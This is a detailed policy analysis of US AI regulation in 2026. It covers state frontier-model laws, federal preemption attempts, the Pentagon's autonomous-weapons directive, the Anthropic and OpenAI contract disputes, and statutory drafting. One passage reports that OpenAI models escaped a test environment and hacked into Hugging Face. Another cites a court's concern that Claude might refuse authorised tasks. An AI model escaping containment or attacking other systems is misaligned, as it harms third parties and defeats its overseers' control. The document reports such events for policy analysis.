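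The law largely lets each company decide what goes in its framework. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that xAI meets the requirement with a bare-bones document that describes its practices in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of the law would have let the attorney general change its definitions by regulation. The final act leaves any change to the legislature, which will get the technology department's first recommendations by 1 January 2027.

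California's SB 53 still gives executive officials two ways to affect what developers must do. First, the state's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's if the federal one is at least substantially equivalent. The office must withdraw that permission if the federal standard later falls short. The second way has weaker safeguards. The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A federal agency could therefore buy access to a model on terms that forbid the developer to publish its risk assessments, and the act's requirement to publish them would not apply.

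New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's model. The RAISE Act's transparency duties are now substantially identical to SB 53's, according to Bullock, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

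New York also gave its Department of Financial Services some power to make rules under the act. The department could use this power to demand more detailed frameworks than California can, or to ask for less under a later governor's appointees. General rulemaking power does not normally let an agency change a number in a statute, so raising the 10²⁶ threshold would probably still take a vote of the legislature.

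### Why an order cannot displace a state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties superior to state law. An agency's regulation can also displace state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make it. An executive order that rests on no statute does not displace state law.

The Supreme Court limited the president's power to override state law in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had found that the United States had denied Mexican prisoners on death row their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases, and Texas refused. The Court ruled six to three for Texas, because neither a treaty nor a statute had given Bush the power to override the state's procedural rules.

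A president has somewhat more power to override state law in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because it interfered with agreements the president had made with foreign governments. If a president signed an international agreement on testing frontier models, the Justice Department could try the same argument against SB 53. That argument would be weak, since *Medellín* limited that line of cases to narrow circumstances, mainly the settlement of claims against foreign countries.

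### What became of the December 2025 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, he told officials to look for powers they already had and use them against the states, but he did not claim that the order itself displaced any state law.

**The Justice Department.** Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force by memo in January 2026, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. It could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. (In November 2026 the department created a separate task force to coordinate its enforcement on AI misuse, as Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported.)

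The commerce argument relies on the "dormant commerce clause", a doctrine that limits state interference with trade even where Congress has not legislated. In a 2025 analysis of the order, Bullock called the argument legally dubious. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although almost all the affected farms were in other states. After *Ross*, a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favours the state's own businesses, and the AI laws at issue do not.

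Supporters of the argument prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets courts strike down a state law if its burden on trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. But *Pike* concerned a rule about where to pack Arizona cantaloupes, and the Court expressly distinguished that rule from safety laws. To strike down New York's RAISE Act under *Pike*, a judge would have to decide that the legislature was wrong to expect any safety benefit from it, and judges usually leave that question to legislators.

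A simpler problem with the argument from existing federal regulations is that hardly any of them cover AI. Bullock also noted that a company with a good case could sue without the department's help. xAI did so in Colorado, and the department then joined its suit.

Trump's order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and other parts of the order depended on that list. A leaked draft had singled out SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculative. The final text dropped both passages, and Bullock, who had thought it "virtually certain" that SB 53 would be a target, now considered it "merely probable".

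The federal executive threatened to withhold broadband grants from states over their AI laws. States could argue that Commerce may not add a condition about AI because Congress set a formula for dividing the money. They could cite a November 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Rhode Island stopped the Transportation Department from making grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. He found that the department had exceeded its statutes, acted arbitrarily and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

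The broadband statute is less favourable to the states. It exempts these grant decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act and lets courts overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid that limit by arguing that Commerce had acted outside the statute, but courts rarely accept this argument. Bullock thought nobody could predict the result. A state that needed the money might give up its bill anyway, because winning in court could take years.

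Trump also told every agency to look for discretionary grants it could withhold. Washington gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and more than a quarter of it is discretionary. The states' chances would depend on how much freedom Congress had left the agency over each grant.

**The Federal Communications Commission (FCC)** was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state transparency laws. Its governing statute covers telecommunications services, which do not include AI. Bullock reports that Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, studied the idea and called it "a Quixotic exercise in futility". Since *Loper Bright*, the FCC could not expect a court to defer to a creative new reading of its powers.

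Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the year's main federal attempts against state AI laws as the order, a White House proposal for legislation and a draft statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). That suggests neither the Commerce list nor an FCC standard had made much progress by late November. Without a list, Commerce could not apply the broadband condition to any state.

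The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when state laws that force companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. It voted 2 to 0 for a draft on 1 July 2026, more than three months late and two days after the Supreme Court confirmed that Trump could dismiss its commissioners. The FTC gave Colorado's AI Act as its example of a law that federal law "impliedly" preempts.

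Bullock had already identified the flaw in this theory, which is that Colorado's act banned only "unlawful" discrimination and did not require any company to make its model produce falsehoods. The FTC had apparently never used its power over deceptive practices to override a state's consumer protection or civil rights law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) told the commission that the draft statement exceeded the agency's authority and violated the First Amendment by having the FTC judge which AI outputs were accurate. The statement was still a proposal in late November. Even a final version would not bind a court, though a company could cite it when asking a judge to block a state law.

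The White House had more success with a letter to the leader of Utah's Senate in February 2026, which said it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The Republican bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its author, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator in the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back. This kind of pressure works mainly on states led by the president's party, and Connecticut's Democratic governor signed a broad AI law the same year.

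### Who weakened Colorado's law?

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the broadest state law of its kind. It covered systems that make or strongly influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and medical care. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Companies that used them also had to assess each system's impact, warn people before it made a decision about them and explain the result.

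None of these provisions took effect. Industry criticised the law, as did Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who had signed it. Attempts to amend it stalled in the 2025 session, and Polis called a special session that August. Competing bills stalled there too, so legislators moved the law's starting date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, as lawyers recount in Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough*. Polis then asked a group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement.

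The federal government became involved late, when the Justice Department moved to intervene on xAI's side in a lawsuit the company filed in the spring of 2026. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument differed from the two theories Trump had named in his order.

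Colorado's attorney general, also a Democrat, joined xAI and the department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines because the legislature might soon change the law. A magistrate judge then shielded companies from penalties until two weeks after any decision on an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. On 14 May Polis signed the replacement, which keeps disclosure duties but drops many of the original safety and testing requirements.

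The timing suggests that companies and the governor drove the retreat, since they had won the delay more than three months before Trump signed his order. Polis disliked the law so much that he had supported federal preemption to get rid of it. Federal pressure probably strengthened industry's position in the final negotiations, but it is hard to say how much, because the talks were already under way. Some of the criticism was also fair. Bullock, who generally supports AI safety laws, thought Colorado's was a bad one that required too much paperwork from companies.

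Weakening the law did not end federal opposition. Nearly seven weeks later, the FTC published its draft, which lawyers writing on Mondaq read as a threat to the weaker law too.

### What Congress has tried

Congress can override state AI laws, and Republican leaders tried twice in 2025. They first put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The last versions applied only to states that accepted a share of $500 million in new broadband money. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year.

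Those proposals offered little federal regulation in return. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered much more in the Great American AI Act, a draft released on 4 June 2026. It would have established the government's AI testing unit in law, given it $100 million a year, and required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The ban would then have lapsed unless Congress renewed it.

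Nobody knew how far that phrase reached, because no earlier preemption statute used it. Trahan's office thought it would displace a California law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the clause to challenge many kinds of state measures in court. The House Democrats' commission on AI declined to support the draft, Mondaq reported.

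The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | Duration |
|---|---|---|
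| Budget bill moratorium, 2025 | Most laws aimed specifically at AI | Ten years |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development | Three years unless renewed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No limit in Trahan's summary |
| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Only rules less protective than the federal ones | Not yet clear |

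The July bill would let the executive amend parts of the law, a power that California's legislature refused to create. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a new under secretary of commerce could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The summary mentions no power to lower them. If the under secretary raised the compute threshold to 10²⁷ operations, the federal safeguards would no longer cover a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶, and the bar on new state obligations might prevent California from replacing them.

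### One national rule or two layers?

Industry usually argues for a single rule on the grounds that obeying fifty different ones is costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group's president, Matt Schruers, has a better example in online safety, where some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his warning that small firms would bear the heaviest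 costs.

This argument is fairly strong for laws like Colorado's, which reach thousands of businesses, but weak for SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Those two laws apply to a handful of very large companies, and a developer can meet most of the requirements of both with the same documents.

Bullock makes a stronger case for federal law. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers, but the developers will choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has given no agency explicit power to set standards for those auditors. Auditors would then compete for clients by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, write rules on conflicts of interest and draw on expertise that no state has. The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model by written order, subject to a hearing and court review. That would be better than the export controls officials used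 in June 2026, which Congress had not designed for the purpose. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

These reasons support passing a federal law, but they don't justify removing the state ones. The best reason to keep both is that the same president can't stop enforcement of both. If Congress displaced SB 53 and a later administration declined to enforce the federal replacement, California could act only if the federal act let states enforce its duties. The July bill lets state attorneys general opt in to enforcement, which would preserve part of this protection. But that would not help if the under secretary had already raised the thresholds or written weak rules, since the states would be enforcing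 those same rules.

A state can act as a second enforcer, as California did in November 2026 when it sued OpenAI over a July incident in which the company's models escaped a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on a general law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would both leave such general laws in place. SB 53 is narrow by comparison, since it counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A general law covers more conduct, but developers have less idea in advance of what it requires.

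Trahan's November outline uses "floor preemption" to keep the benefits of both federal and state rules. States may go further than the federal rules but not do less. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues for a similar approach in which Congress would match the strongest state protections. Companies would gain less from a floor because states could still add different requirements. Courts or an agency would also have to decide which state rules are more protective, which may be hard if, for example, a state requires faster but fewer incident reports.

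The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but a bill that protects stronger state laws would need Republican votes in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, who has spent a year attacking those laws. A bill on Trump's terms would need Democratic votes. If neither side compromises, SB 53 will stay in force and the RAISE Act will take effect on schedule.

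## What does the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons show about directives, contracts and statutes?

State laws have little effect on how the military uses AI, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The limits on military AI come from the Pentagon's directives, its contracts with developers and, if Congress finishes this year's defence bill, a statute. All three include some version of the same safeguard, which requires people to keep some control over AI systems that use force. In 2026 Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive, the Pentagon blacklisted a developer that wanted stricter contract terms, and a Senate committee voted to write the safeguard into law.

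### Directive 3000.09

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the current version in January 2023. The directive mainly concerns weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself without anyone having to approve each strike.

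The directive is stricter about procedure. The armed services must test a weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions from its operator. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the military fields them. If the services later make a substantial change to the algorithms, missions or targets, they need both approvals again.

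Some weapons don't need this senior review, including weapons that attack only targets an operator has chosen and supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a crewed ship. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons at all.

Suppose commanders wanted drones that find and attack enemy soldiers on their own, and wanted them in combat within six weeks. The drones would need both sets of approvals. But the deputy secretary can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need, and either he or the secretary can rewrite the directive, for example by exempting attack drones or narrowing the definition of an autonomous weapon. Military functions are exempt from notice and comment, so the Pentagon would not have to seek public comment on the change.

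Congress has mostly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. A 2023 act requires the secretary of defence to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and a 2024 act added regular reports on the lethal autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. Neither act makes the secretary wait before a change takes effect.

### An overdue revision

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in May 2026 that the directive needed updating. On 5 June, Trump ordered the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to issue an update within 90 days and to review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a modest revision of the definitions.

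The president wanted a new directive by 3 September. In mid-August, *DoW Issuances*, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the administration's second name for the Defense Department), still showed the 2023 text unchanged. No replacement had become public by early December, so the old directive was apparently still in force three months after the deadline.

Trump removed other safeguards immediately. In the same memorandum, he rescinded Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its "associated guidance". The guidance had barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions critical to launching nuclear weapons. Trump also ordered a new policy on how national security agencies govern AI, which may contain a similar ban. In 2024, Congress had declared, in a statement of policy rather than a prohibition, that AI should not compromise the principle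 that people must carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

The military can also change its plans without amending the directive. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a person initiates them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine's chapter on the future doesn't authorise any weapon, but it could affect what officials regard as an "appropriate" level of human judgment.

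Staff may also not follow internal policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO review of ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. The GAO asked about a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is separate from Directive 3000.09. Officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the memo's principles, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers. But the office that teaches staff about the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

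Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo, not a department instruction. A directive has more authority inside the Pentagon than a memo, but the person who can change it is also in charge of the people who must obey it.

### Why Anthropic lost its contract

A developer can try to get a stricter safeguard by refusing to sell without one. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was using, had contract terms that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use any technology it bought for every lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, and the two sides could not agree.

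Hegseth first proposed using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its technology. Then, on 27 February 2026, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label historically used for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The company stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, as well as business with companies that supply the military.

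Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in its favour on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had blacklisted it without giving it a chance to respond. But she also wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

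Anthropic lost the other case, in which a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a different statute by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the designation depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it was considering further review. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department.

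The California ruling protects a developer that publicly argues for stricter terms, but it does not oblige the Pentagon to accept them. The Washington ruling makes insisting on those terms riskier, because a court has now accepted that limits built into a model can justify excluding its maker. A contract can therefore hold a stricter safeguard than the directive only while the Pentagon needs the developer more than it objects to the limit. The Pentagon had found another supplier by the day it blacklisted Anthropic.

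### What OpenAI's contract says about human control

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February and published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI also claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

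The published clause is weaker than the red line on weapons. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause therefore doesn't prohibit using the system to direct autonomous weapons where no law, regulation or policy requires human control.

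Directive 3000.09 may not require human control of a weapon even now. It calls for human judgment, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from manual control. The Pentagon could therefore argue that the condition in OpenAI's contract does not apply to a drone that a commander has properly decided to launch.

OpenAI said the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so its systems would have to stay within current standards even if the government later relaxed them. When someone asked on social media which provision did this, Katrina Mulligan, who leads the company's national security partnerships, quoted the contract language. She added that OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law at the time of signing.

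Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the contract's published wording does not lock in current law. A use is "lawful" if the law permits it when it happens, so the contract allows more uses if the law loosens. They read the contract's mention of Directive 3000.09 as a description of current policy that adds no separate duty. Bullock, whom they quote, reads the contract the same way and notes that the department can change its own policies whenever it wants.

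They cite six Supreme Court cases in support and treat two as the closest parallels. *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911) concerned a railway that gave an injured couple free passes for life in 1871. Congress banned free passes in 1906, the railway stopped honouring the couple's passes, and they sued. The Court held that the promise was no longer enforceable, because private contracts cannot limit Congress's power to regulate commerce.

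*United States v. Winstar* (1996) concerned savings banks that had rescued failing rivals in the 1980s. Regulators had promised them favourable accounting treatment, but Congress abolished it in 1989, leaving some of the banks insolvent. Their contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes". Howard and Versweyveld read the Court as taking this to include future statutes, so the clause did not limit the banks' obligations to the rules in force when they signed.

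Their conclusion is probably right, but more because of the contract's wording than because of *Mottley* or *Winstar*. Congress had made the Mottleys' passes illegal, whereas the Pentagon could relax its directive and still lawfully keep a stricter promise to OpenAI. *Winstar* also helps companies in one respect. The banks had to obey the new law, but the government was liable for breaking its promise to keep the old treatment.

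OpenAI's argument is stronger on testing. The contract cites the directive by date, 25 January 2023, and says that AI in these weapons "must undergo" rigorous testing. A court could read that sentence as a duty tied to the 2023 version. But the sentence on human control has no date, and testing a weapon doesn't ensure that a person controls it.

### What a freezing clause would have to say

A freezing clause keeps a contract under the law in force on the day the parties signed it. Such clauses appear mainly in international investment agreements, where a company fears that the host country will change the rules once the company has built a mine or a power station. Experts whom Howard and Versweyveld consulted could not recall one in American government procurement.

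To do what OpenAI claims, the contract would have to turn the 2023 directive into a promise by the Pentagon. It might say that the department will not use the system in any way the directive of 25 January 2023 would have forbidden, even if it later amends, replaces or waives that directive. The contract would also have to give OpenAI a remedy, such as the right to suspend service.

Howard and Versweyveld doubt that even an explicit clause would bind the government. Courts have held that every federal contract implicitly protects the government from liability for its "public and general" acts, such as a new statute that applies to everyone. Justice Antonin Scalia also wrote in *Winstar* that governments do not ordinarily agree to limit their own lawmaking powers. These are serious obstacles to a clause that tries to stop the law from changing, but less serious for one that only limits how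 the government uses a single product. The Pentagon could rewrite its directive for every other weapon and still keep a promise about how it uses OpenAI's models.

The clause would be hard to enforce in either case. A contractor that proves a breach can usually recover money, but a court is unlikely to order the military to stop using a system during a conflict. The Pentagon can also generally end a contract for its own convenience and sign another without the clause.

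Freezing the directive would also preserve its weaknesses, including the vague word "appropriate" and the waiver for urgent military need. A plain prohibition would be simpler and stronger: the department will not use the system to select or attack targets unless a person approves each attack. OpenAI moved closer to this model for surveillance on 2 March, when it announced an added term against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data the government has bought. But the term begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", and OpenAI announced no similar change on weapons.

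### OpenAI's technical controls

OpenAI also relies on safeguards outside the contract. It provides its models only through the cloud, and it says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. It runs its own safety software, including classifiers that it can update to detect forbidden uses. Its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also take part in the work. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms.

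These controls have an advantage over legal wording because OpenAI can refuse a request without persuading a judge. The drones in the earlier example could not carry an OpenAI model into an area where the enemy jams communications. Keeping the model in the cloud is less of a barrier where communications work, since a model in a data centre could in principle choose targets and send them to a drone. OpenAI would then depend on its classifiers and staff to detect this use.

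Trump's June memorandum could undermine these controls. He told national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable it, or materially change it without the government's approval. Safety software that blocks a commander's request arguably prevents use, and updating a classifier might count as a material change.

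Agency heads must also terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. They can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report them to the White House. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the targets as companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has told OpenAI to give up its controls, which the company announced in February as a safeguard it would keep for itself. But since June, the president's policy has given the Pentagon grounds to object to them.

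### The Senate committee's text

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill with rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The vote was 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Most of the AI text came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the committee's draft. The committee also supported autonomous weapons, urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

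The draft repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds practical requirements, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The system must give them enough data to monitor it and must record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in an incident repository.

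If Congress enacted these requirements, Hegseth could not remove them by reissuing the directive. Operators would have to be able to stop the attack drones, however urgent the mission. A president might claim that his power as commander in chief lets him ignore such a rule in wartime, but under *Youngstown* his power is weakest when he acts against the expressed will of Congress.

Other parts of the Senate draft give the executive more discretion. Systems would have to comply with international law, the rules of engagement and "Department of Defense policy", and the department can change its own policy. This reference weakens the draft less than a similar one weakens OpenAI's contract, where department policy helps determine whether the limit on weapons applies at all. Under the draft, complying with policy is one of several duties, so a looser policy would not cancel the duty to provide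 a means of shutdown.

The word "appropriate" is a bigger weakness. The directive has never clearly defined it, and if the statute doesn't either, the Pentagon will in practice decide what it means. Courts rarely second-guess military judgements of this kind, and probably no one would have standing to sue before a weapon caused harm.

The committee would also turn the directive's review process into law, so the secretary could no longer abolish it. How much protection this gives will depend on whether the final act also copies the deputy secretary's power to waive the senior review for urgent military need. If it does, commanders could still get their drones in six weeks without that review, and a waiver in a statute would be even harder to challenge than one in a directive.

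The draft makes the Pentagon's office for operational testing responsible for checking that these systems work as expected against adaptive enemies. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress could refuse the cut, but a statutory duty to test will have little effect if the office has too few people to do the testing.

The ban on nuclear use is the firmest provision. The Pentagon could not use AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", and officials would have no discretion to judge what is appropriate. But the ban is narrow and would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to prohibit in a separate bill. AI could also produce a warning and recommend a response to a president, as long as he made the decision himself.

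### Where the defence bill stands

The House passed its version on 22 July, largely along party lines. It includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The incident repository therefore has a good chance of surviving negotiations in some form. The Senate had failed to open debate on its version a week earlier, when Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to Trump's military actions against Iran.

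In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final text, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, partly because of a dispute over total defence spending. The chambers had not finished by early December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so it will probably pass this one eventually. But negotiators can drop any provision, and both versions lapse if Congress does not finish by early January. Democrats could then put the AI rules into a new bill, since two of their senators wrote most of them.

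The Senate committee also authorised a separate military command for autonomous systems, which Hegseth wants to have working by October 2027. Support for it in the bill looked tenuous by early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. A full combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the officials running the project are preparing to go ahead without new legislation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that they wrote on 30 November that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". If Congress passes nothing, Hegseth could probably still build much of the command, and the main limits on its weapons would remain in a directive that the president has ordered him to rewrite.

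## Which drafting features make a statute harder for the executive to weaken?

A vague word or a broad waiver could undo much of the protection in the Senate's draft on autonomous weapons. Drafters of other statutes have faced this problem for decades, and courts have tested many of their solutions. One of the longest-tested is in the US law on appliance efficiency, which lets the energy secretary tighten a standard but not loosen one. In 2004 this restriction stopped the government from weakening a rule on air conditioners. Since 2025 the Trump administration has been looking for ways around it.

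### Duties and numbers

A statute that says an official "shall" act creates a duty, while "may" lets the official choose. The history of the appliance law suggests that the word "shall" alone does little to ensure action. In 1978 Congress told the Department of Energy to set binding standards for household appliances, unless a standard would save little energy, was not feasible or was not economically justified. The department missed several deadlines, then used the exceptions to decide in 1983 that none of nine priority products needed a standard. In 1985 a court found its reasoning unsupported. By then the programme was ten years old and had produced no standards, as the Second Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004) recounts.

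In 1987 Congress set numerical efficiency standards for appliances itself, using a text that an environmental group and appliance makers had negotiated. Most central air conditioners, for example, had to have a seasonal energy efficiency ratio (SEER) of at least 10. SEER is the cooling a machine delivers over a season divided by the electricity it uses.

Numerical standards written into a statute have held up well. In May 2025 the Department of Energy proposed to rescind many of its own standards, but it did not propose to go below any level that Congress had set. Standards for external power supplies would return to the levels Congress set in 2007, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOE Proposes Rescission of Conservation Standards for Several Covered Products* (2025).

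An efficiency standard, like a compute threshold, becomes outdated as technology improves, and SEER 10 was well behind the technology by 2001. Officials can also change what the number measures. Congress limited showerheads to 2.5 gallons a minute in 1992, and the department later defined a showerhead so that all the nozzles on one fitting shared that limit. It repealed the definition in April 2025. The limit is still 2.5 gallons, but a manufacturer can now argue that it applies to each nozzle separately. Officials could weaken an AI statute's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in the same way if they could decide which operations count as training.

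### The air conditioner case

The 1987 act also contains an anti-backsliding clause, which bars later decisions under a statute from lowering the protection already reached. Under 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), the energy secretary "may not prescribe any amended standard" that lets a covered product use more energy or be less efficient.

On 22 January 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president, the Federal Register published a Clinton administration rule that raised the minimum efficiency standard for air conditioners from SEER 10 to SEER 13. Manufacturers had five years to comply, but the rule was due to enter the Code of Federal Regulations on 21 February. The Department of Energy postponed that date by two months without asking for comments, and in April it postponed it indefinitely. Meanwhile, the manufacturers' trade association had asked for SEER 12. In May 2002 the department withdrew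 the SEER 13 rule and adopted SEER 12, which allowed new air conditioners to use about 8 per cent more electricity for the same cooling.

Three advocacy groups and ten states challenged the change. The department admitted that the clause would stop it from weakening an established standard, but argued that SEER 13 had never become one. In its view, the clause applied only once a standard had entered the code or the department had finished reconsidering it, whichever came later.

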